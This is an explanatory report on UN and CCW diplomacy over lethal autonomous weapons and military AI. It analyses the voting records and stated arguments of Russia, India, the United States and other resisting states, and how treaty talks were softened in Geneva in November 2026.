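# Russia, India and other states that resist new international rules on military AI

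## What the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons say and who voted against them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has voted on a resolution about them every year since 2023. Large majorities supported each resolution, while a small group of states, which changed from year to year, voted against or abstained. Russia has opposed every resolution and China has abstained on each. India moved from opposition to support, and the United States moved from support to opposition.

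### Autonomous weapons, military AI and the law of war

A weapon is autonomous if its software, rather than a person, picks the target. A munition that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software recognises as a tank is autonomous, but a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides to fire at a particular vehicle is not. Navies have for decades used guns of this type, which fire automatically at incoming missiles. Most current concern is about newer systems that can attack people, or that search a wide area for a long time with nobody supervising each strike.

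States argued for years over the exact legal definition of autonomous weapons, partly because the wording would decide which existing weapons any new rule covers. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed in Geneva on 5 September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. No treaty contains that definition yet. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the next round, in November, ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to rules.

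Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons. It covers every military use of artificial intelligence, including software that sorts surveillance images, plans supply routes or advises a commander. A program that proposes targets for an officer to approve is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as the officer really decides. The General Assembly has addressed the two subjects in separate resolutions, and several states have voted differently on them.

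Both are already subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Under IHL, a commander must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. Most lawyers also regard them as customary law, which binds states outside the Protocol, such as India and the United States. None of these rules mentions autonomy. The central disagreement between states is whether the existing rules are enough or a new treaty is needed alongside them.

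### Two forums, Geneva and New York

The older of the two forums is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on landmines and booby-traps and one that bans blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be a legally binding instrument, which creates obligations for the states that join it. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the CCW has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss these weapons.

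The group has never had a mandate to negotiate. On 17 November 2023 the CCW's parties gave it up to 20 days of meetings over the next two years to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) points out that this wording did not oblige anyone to negotiate or adopt a protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

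The General Assembly decides by majority vote. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and where every member state may vote. If the committee approves the draft, the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later. Opponents can register their disagreement at both stages, but a handful of them cannot block a text that most states want.

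Winning a vote gives the majority limited power. Under Article 11 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may consider principles on disarmament and the regulation of armaments and make recommendations about them. Its decisions on the UN's own budget and internal business are binding, so the Secretary-General has to write a report when the Assembly requests one. But its calls on states to act are not binding, even on states that voted in favour.

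### What the Assembly asked for

Pressure for an Assembly resolution had been building for a year. In 2022, seventy states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for IHL, jointly called for new international law. The Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026.

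In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241 of December 2023, the General Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them, including views on how to address the concerns these weapons raise and what role humans should have in the use of force. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, considered this agenda item critical because it gave states a second forum in which to pursue the matter.

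The resolution contained neither a ban nor a decision to negotiate one. The Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, a member of the coalition that supported the resolution, said in a statement carried by Atlas of Wars that the text did not call for negotiations but would build confidence towards them. Some governments that voted for it wanted more. Egypt told the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

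In Resolution 79/62, of December 2024, the Assembly went further and mandated informal talks in New York in 2025 on the dangers of these weapons and possible ways to control them, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, written for the Arms Control Association, a US research group. The talks brought in the many UN members that have never joined the CCW, and representatives of 96 states attended in May 2025.

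In resolution 80/57, of December 2025, the Assembly shifted its focus back to Geneva and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". This was the closest that any of the three texts came to a treaty. The resolution did not schedule more talks in New York and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the Stop Killer Robots coalition regretted that the text did not mandate more informal talks. It called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect what the coalition saw as most states' wish to start treaty negotiations urgently. Austria had tabled the draft with 30 co-sponsors. The preamble noted the Secretary-General's call for a "two-tier approach", under which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate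 the rest.

Because the resolutions asked for so little, a vote in favour is weak evidence that a state wants a treaty. In September 2025, three months before 164 states voted for resolution 80/57, only 42 had joined a statement in the GGE saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's current draft. Votes against are more revealing for the same reason. The 2023 resolution contained no ban, so a state could not have opposed it for imposing one.

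### The votes

The table gives each result as votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The named states are those that voted against or abstained in the full Assembly.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164-5-8, 1 November | 152-4-11, 22 December | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
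| 79/62 (2024) | 161-3-13, 5 November | 166-3-15, 2 December | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156-5-8, 6 November | 164-6-7, 1 December | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

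The names for 2023 and 2024 come from the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The names for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

A fourth vote seems to have taken place in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches none of the committee or Assembly results from the three earlier years, so it probably refers to the First Committee's vote in 2026. The table omits this vote because the total in favour does not show which states voted against.

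The total number of yes votes is a poor guide to changes of opinion. It rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) presented the new figure as a record that showed the urgency of a treaty. But 26 states had not voted in 2023, when the vote fell three days before Christmas, and 17 of them voted in favour a year later. Among the states that voted both times, four moved to yes (Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates) and seven moved from yes to abstention, a net loss of three yes votes.

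The number of states that voted no or abstained is steadier, at 15 in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. This is a small minority by the Assembly's standards. On the same day in December 2025, 45 states voted against the resolution on the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The opponents also do not reject the Geneva forum itself. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the First Committee and the Assembly both adopted that year's general resolution on the CCW without a vote.

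States can also request a vote on a single paragraph. Iran, Russia and the United States did so for the 2025 text, and the Assembly voted separately on eleven of its paragraphs. Five passed with no vote against, even from the text's most determined opponents. One of these five begins by affirming international law and the UN Charter (147-0-9). The most contested paragraph drew five votes against and 14 abstentions.

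### Which states moved

Eight states voted against or abstained in all three years. Belarus and Russia voted against every time, while China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained every time. North Korea abstained in 2023 and then voted against twice, and Israel abstained twice before voting against in 2025. Another 18 states voted against or abstained in one or two of the three years.

India moved further towards support than any other state. It was one of four states to vote against in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025.

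The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one of 2025. Burundi made the same switch, and Argentina went from support to abstention. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Russia and the United States opposed the 2025 resolution and China abstained.

Six eastern European states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine) voted in favour in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 only Poland among them still abstained, and none of the six voted against. The UN's account of the 2025 vote lists only the states that opposed or abstained, so it does not show whether the other five voted in favour or were absent.

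### Military AI in general and nuclear command

In 2024 the Assembly also addressed military AI as a separate subject. Resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, had much the same purpose as the first resolution on autonomous weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to gather views on the opportunities and risks of military AI, with a focus on uses other than LAWS. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it.

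The follow-up in 2025 provided for informal exchanges among states in Geneva. It passed by 167-5-5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The same ten states had taken the same positions in the First Committee, where the result was 163-5-5 according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). (The Arms Control Association gave the committee's result as 166-5-5.)

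That committee record also lists China, India and Türkiye in favour. China and Türkiye thus endorsed talks on military AI as a whole in the same session in which they abstained on autonomous weapons. Belarus, which has consistently opposed the LAWS resolutions, abstained on this one. Russia and the United States did not always vote alike in the separate votes on this resolution's operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly affirms, asks or decides. The United States cast the only vote against the first, while Russia and India abstained. On the fourth, the United States voted in favour and Russia abstained again.

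A third subject, new in 2025, was the use of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, far less support than either of the others received. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the earlier committee vote as 115-8-44.

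Six of those nine states have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against. France and the United Kingdom had voted for the LAWS resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and were not among the opponents or abstainers in 2025.

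## The reasons these states give, and how well they hold up

A state may give its reasons in a short statement, called an explanation of vote, before or after a vote. The fullest set of these statements on autonomous weapons dates from 1 November 2023, when the First Committee first voted on the subject, and appears in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). States that opposed the resolution or abstained made four arguments: IHL already covers these weapons, the CCW is the only proper forum, states have not agreed what the weapons are, and the weapons have military and humanitarian benefits.

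The table covers explanations of vote on the LAWS resolutions from 2023 to 2025. A dash means only that the state did not use the argument in those explanations.

| State | Existing IHL is enough | CCW is the proper forum | Definition or scope unclear | Weapons have benefits | Stated view of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rejects any treaty or moratorium |
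| Israel | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Existing law suffices for any future use |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | Yes | Civilian uses of the technology | Not without an agreed definition |
| India | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| China | – | Yes | Yes | – | Would ban fully autonomous weapons when conditions are right |
| Iran | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| United States | – | Yes | – | – | Too early to negotiate (2023) |

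The explanations confirm that a state's vote is a poor guide to its view of a treaty. In 2023 the United States and Australia voted yes but told the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument. China abstained but said it supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons once states had reached a common understanding on matters such as how to define them.

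China's offer is narrower than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, it described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to switch off once started, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not switch off, and a ban on these terms would not cover most systems now in development.

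### The CCW as the only forum

All seven states in the table prefer the CCW, and so do many that voted for the resolutions. They argue that the GGE brings together the states that develop these weapons and military and legal experts, and that it weighs military needs against humanitarian concerns. In 2025 the United Kingdom read out a statement for 15 states, including Türkiye, Japan and Poland. They insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and leave the nature of the outcome open, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025).

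The "parallel process" these states worry about has precedents. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions found the CCW too slow or too weak, and concluded treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. Many large military powers never joined these treaties. At the same 2023 meeting, Russia cast the only vote against each treaty's annual resolution, and India, Iran, Israel and the United States abstained on both. Russia complained that the cluster munitions treaty bans some types but allows high-technology ones, which benefits the states that make them. Brazil, which voted for the LAWS resolution, also objected to how states had negotiated that treaty in parallel to the CCW.

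A treaty has limited effect if the main users of a weapon don't join it. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has a drawback, because it works by consensus and any member can block an agreement. Egypt told the committee in 2023 that the convention's Group of Governmental Experts had made minimal progress because some states believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology and therefore resisted fair rules.

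Japan or Türkiye could insist on the CCW and still negotiate a treaty there one day. Russia wants the subject kept in the CCW but opposes a treaty there too, so its argument about the forum is in effect an argument against having a treaty at all. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

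### The missing definition

Much of the dispute about definitions concerns the word "lethal". China complained in 2023 that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems". Israel warned that dropping "lethal" would broaden the debate and slow it down, and India and Iran had similar objections. Russia also complained about inconsistent terms, in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

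Without the word "lethal", a rule could cover systems that only disable drones or destroy unmanned radar stations. But lethality depends on circumstances as much as on design, since a weapon built to destroy vehicles also kills the people inside them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) leaves "lethal" out of its own definition partly for this reason.

Türkiye made the argument most carefully. It said that a treaty without an agreed definition would not serve its purpose and might be open to abuse. It also said that the underlying technologies, such as sensors and computer vision, have civilian uses. It proposed starting with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures.

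States can reasonably want to know what a ban would cover before accepting one, but it is less clear why they must settle this before negotiations begin. Negotiators often settle definitions last. The parties to the cluster munitions treaty, for example, defined a cluster munition during the final round of talks. The argument also became weaker once a definition was agreed in September 2026. Treaty negotiations still did not follow, so the lack of a definition cannot have been the only obstacle.

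### Better than human operators?

Russia is the main advocate of the weapons' benefits. In 2023 it argued that they can carry out tasks more effectively than human operators and with less risk of error. It cited GGE presentations on their use in defence, against terrorist threats and against mines. It objected each year that the drafts dwelt on risks.

The claim is plausible for some narrow tasks. A gun that must hit an incoming missile within seconds cannot wait for a person to approve each shot. Russia's statements contain no data for harder tasks, such as telling a fighter from a farmer. Even an average error rate would not settle the matter, because IHL requires a judgement about each attack, and a fault in shared software can recur in every weapon that runs it.

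Even where the benefits are real, they count against a total ban rather than against regulation. The two-tier approach that Egypt and others support would still allow missile defence.

### India's three votes

India's reasoning changed much less than its votes. When it explained its vote against the 2023 resolution, it called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the appropriate forum, said parallel processes duplicated effort, and asked for common understandings on definitions. It also objected to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability". It did not claim that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

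India's Permanent Mission to the UN gives the same reasons in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024). India abstained that year on the resolution and on two of its operative paragraphs, including the one that set up talks in New York. It voted against a paragraph that broadened the scope beyond lethal weapons, and against another on human rights law and international criminal law, which it considered outside the First Committee's remit.

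India voted yes a year later and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025). India did not list the concerns, but two changes match its earlier complaints. The new resolution ordered no further talks in New York, and the paragraph on applicable law that the UN General Assembly adopted mentioned human rights law but not international criminal law. India still abstained on that paragraph.

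India objects to the substance of applying human rights law, as well as the procedure. It voted for the separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and 2025, but stated both times that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)*, 2024 and 2025). Russia went further in 2025, saying that human rights law applies only in peacetime. But the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that human rights protection does not cease in war, although IHL decides when a killing in combat is unlawful. This matters in practice because human rights law gives victims' families stronger grounds to demand an investigation and a remedy.

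India's yes vote was not an endorsement of a treaty. According to MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from a defence research institute in New Delhi, India prefers a voluntary political declaration in the CCW and considers binding restrictions premature and possibly counterproductive while the technology is young. The brief is an analyst's reading, not a government statement, but it fits India's record. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory, and joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which impose the same ban on everyone. The brief also cites China's military modernisation and Pakistan's nuclear arsenal as reasons for India to keep its options open.

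### Why the United States changed its vote

In 2023 the United States supported the resolution because it expected the Secretary-General's report to help the GGE, and it warned against any parallel process. In 2025 it said it opposed the new text because two paragraphs, including the one that referred to future negotiations, contained language that the CCW's parties had not agreed on. It also objected that the resolution endorsed the New York consultations, which it called unhelpful, and would bring the subject back to the Assembly before the outcome of the 2026 review conference was known.

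The reference to negotiations was new, so a state that had always opposed early negotiations could vote no without changing its position. The United States' complaint about the New York talks is harder to reconcile with its record, because it had voted for the 2024 resolution that created them. President Trump took office between the two votes, in January 2025.

The United States also changed its vote on the military AI resolution. The main new element in that resolution was three days of informal exchanges, the Netherlands explained when it introduced the draft (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The US delegation nevertheless warned of a path towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, the Arms Control Association reports. This suggests that the LAWS vote was part of a broader US turn against international AI rules.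 The United States continued to call the GGE the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia, Israel and Türkiye all call existing law sufficient. Their statements are brief, but the full argument needs four premises:

1. IHL applies to autonomous weapons.
2. Its rules are definite enough to decide particular cases.
3. National reviews of new weapons secure compliance.
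4. A treaty would add nothing, or would do harm.

Almost nobody disputes that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. The UN Group of Governmental Experts affirmed this by consensus in 2019 in 11 guiding principles, and both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the states that want a treaty start from it. Iran is a partial exception. In 2025 it said, of military AI in general, that it was premature to claim IHL fully applies to AI, and it wanted a study first. If Iran were right, the case for relying on existing law would be weaker. Since the two sides otherwise agree that IHL applies, this point doesn't settle whether new rules are needed.

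It is much more doubtful whether the rules are definite enough. The ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. IHL nonetheless requires people to judge each attack in its context. The law does not specify how much they must know in advance, or how long a weapon may search before that judgement no longer holds.

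Some opponents of early treaty talks concede part of this. The United States and Australia told the committee in 2023 that states must clarify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons before they could negotiate a treaty. They and five other states had proposed draft articles for this purpose. Such work would be unnecessary if it were already clear how IHL applies. Türkiye said that weapons without "meaningful human control" conflict with IHL, but no IHL treaty contains that phrase, and states disagree about what it requires.

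Weapons reviews are meant to catch problems before a weapon is used in battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, China, Belarus, North Korea and Saudi Arabia are parties to the Protocol. India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and the United States are not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. The United States reviews new weapons under its own military regulations. Of the three states that rely most on existing law, only Russia has a treaty obligation to carry out these reviews.

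The ICRC regards weapons reviews as necessary but not sufficient. A reviewer has to predict what a weapon will do, which is difficult if its software responds to surroundings nobody tested or changes after approval. States need not publish the results, and no outside body checks them. Two states can also approve the same system under different standards. A review assesses the weapon in its expected uses, so it cannot replace the commander's judgement about a particular attack.

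The last premise combines two claims that are in tension. A treaty that repeated existing law would restrict nobody further, so the harm these states fear must come from rules that forbid something now lawful. Treaty supporters want such rules. Pakistan called in 2023 for a new CCW protocol with both prohibitions and regulations. Egypt argued that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical.

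The ICRC set out a detailed proposal in May 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For the rest, it recommended:

- restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- limiting how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon may operate;
- confining use to situations without civilians or civilian objects;
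- requiring human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Russia rejects the ethical basis of such rules, saying in 2023 that "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience could not be the sole ground for restricting a weapon. The wording comes from the Martens clause, which preserves those principles as a protection where no treaty rule exists. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself, but it can still give states a reason to write a new rule. States have done so before, when the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 even though general IHL already applied to lasers.

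Russia also suspects that new rules would favour its rivals. It said the 2025 resolution on military AI took an exclusively Western approach, built on criteria such as "human-centred" use that IHL does not contain. It also objected to the resolution's references to REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, which it considers non-inclusive. Iran had made a related complaint about the first LAWS resolution, saying that it cited a meeting that had deliberately excluded some states.

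### A munition that hunts for an hour

Suppose a commander launches a munition over an area of 25 square kilometres. For up to an hour, it searches for armoured vehicles and dives on the first one its software recognises. Enemy tanks are somewhere in the area, but civilians are also travelling on its roads. The munition has no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

IHL settles part of the case. It allows attacks on tanks but not on buses, so if tests show that the software often mistakes buses for tanks, the commander may not use it here. A commander who has no idea what the munition might hit may not launch it either. Defenders of existing law can fairly say that it forbids the worst uses of this weapon.

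The proportionality rule is harder to apply. Suppose that nine times in ten, a munition finds a tank where a strike would kill no civilians, and one time in ten it finds the tank next to a crowded road, where a strike would kill ten. The expected toll is one civilian per tank, which many commanders would accept. A person watching the tank pass the crowd might well refuse to fire. IHL does not specify whether the "attack" that must not cause excessive civilian harm is the launch or the strike.

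The duty of precaution raises a similar problem. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander without a video link cannot learn either of these things after the launch, and no one can cancel the attack. The duty could be read as requiring the commander to choose a weapon with a link whenever one is available, or as requiring only what is feasible with the weapon in use. A national review would not resolve this, because the munition could pass on the ground that its use over an empty desert would be lawful.

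The ICRC's proposed rules would clearly make the launch unlawful, because civilians are present and nobody can intervene, even though the target type is acceptable. But the same rules would also forbid the launch if only one civilian car were in the area and the tanks were about to shell a town, a case in which existing law might allow it. Russia and other opponents of new restrictions can cite such cases. Treaty supporters reply that a fixed limit protects more civilians overall than leaving each commander to judge alone, under pressure and an hour in advance.

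## How treaty negotiations were blocked in Geneva in November 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference every five years to decide the convention's future work. At the seventh, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, more than half of the 128 parties wanted to open negotiations on a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it will be binding.

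### How one objection becomes a veto

The chair of a CCW meeting proposes a decision and asks whether any party objects, instead of holding a vote. A single objection blocks the decision, but a party that dislikes it can let it pass by staying silent.

The parties need consensus to adopt an agenda, give an expert group its mandate, approve the group's report and adopt a protocol. A state that opposes a treaty can block it at any of these steps. Opponents also have less to lose if the parties agree on nothing, because the law then stays as it is. Supporters have a reason to accept weak wording rather than none, because an expert group stops meeting when its mandate runs out.

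A CCW protocol takes effect once 20 states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent, so a state can avoid unwanted obligations without a veto. Russia could have let others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out of it. The veto lets Russia stop other states from writing rules under the CCW at all.

The previous review conference, in December 2021, had already ended without launching negotiations, after eight years of discussion. People who followed the talks said Russia, India and the United States doubted that a treaty was needed, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) also lists the United Kingdom and Israel among the opponents.

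### The expert group's report

The GGE's last mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States could therefore treat the elements as a first draft of a treaty or as material for voluntary guidelines, depending on whether they wanted a treaty.

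The group met for 30 days over three years under Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text. It adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day. A week later, In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that debate. The nonbinding report contains the agreed description of LAWS, affirms that IHL applies, calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

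Several states told the same meeting what had been cut from the report. Brazil said that every earlier version had referred to the weapons' reliability and predictability and to the traceability of their use. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews after a weapon is modified. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC said that bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people had broad support but were dropped. A rule on predictability would have limited how uncertain a commander may be about what a weapon will hit, which would have helped with a case like the munition that searches for targets for an hour.

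France and Spain said that the report keeps the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations, while Cuba listed it among the elements that had been lost.

Austria said that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. Human Rights Watch (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Stop Killer Robots accused the same two countries and their allies, AFP reports. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but the US statement in September is consistent with part of their accusation. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems, which is one of the points Ireland missed.

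### Two timetables for a protocol

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were CCW parties. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and producing a draft protocol before the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal specified no prohibitions and left the content to the negotiators. Magnus Løvold, whose reports on the conference are the most detailed, works for Lex International, a Geneva group that campaigns for a treaty.

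Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027, another 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened with a dispute over observers' rights, and on Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers such as the European Union speaking at CCW meetings, as they had long done. Delegates got around the veto by meeting informally, but the EU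 and other observers had to stay outside, writes Stanciuc, citing Politico and the US broadcaster NPR. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The table shows how the wording changed after that, according to Løvold's reconstruction.

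| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | All operative parts in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | Mainly to specify and codify existing IHL, with further rules "where appropriate" |
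| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions | An explicit presumption in favour of a protocol appeared and then disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding provisions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" both gone |

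Friday afternoon's draft protocol mainly codified existing law, so it already conceded much of the argument that existing law is enough. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters kept making concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

The timings and intermediate drafts come from Løvold, but other sources confirm the main course of events. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Associated Press also describes a softened agreement. However, Thöni spoke of several objectors without naming them, whereas Løvold, reporting at second hand, attributes the last objections to Russia alone.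 Løvold's headline also blames the United States, but his account of the final hours gives no example of a US objection to a particular word.

### What the adopted words commit states to

Under the decision, a group of government experts will work on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The parties have not promised to finish the text, adopt it or make it binding. Any party can still block the group's draft, and turning it into a protocol would require consensus again at a later meeting.

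A treaty remains possible under the new mandate, provided that no party objects. Both "elaborate" and "instrument" have appeared in mandates that led to treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. That mandate, however, specified a convention from the start. The word "instrument" is vaguer, but in 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs that fighting leaves behind, and in 2003 they adopted a binding protocol.

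Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty. Comparison with earlier mandates gives her view some support. In 2023 the parties asked only for elements of an instrument, but now they have asked for the instrument itself, with a date and an agreed description of the weapons to start from. Thöni expects the talks to work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, so he has not given up on the two tiers even though the wording for them has been removed.

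UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026, and the decision fell far short of that. Ziegler (2026) reported the result under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

### What each resisting state did

Russia did the most to prevent negotiations. It blocked the agenda, kept observers out and, by Løvold's account, rejected the word "negotiate" even after the draft no longer included a promise of anything binding. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to any negotiations, though some delegates thought this claim was a tactic. Russia had taken a similar position in September, when it said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that the GGE "should remain a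 forum for discussions".

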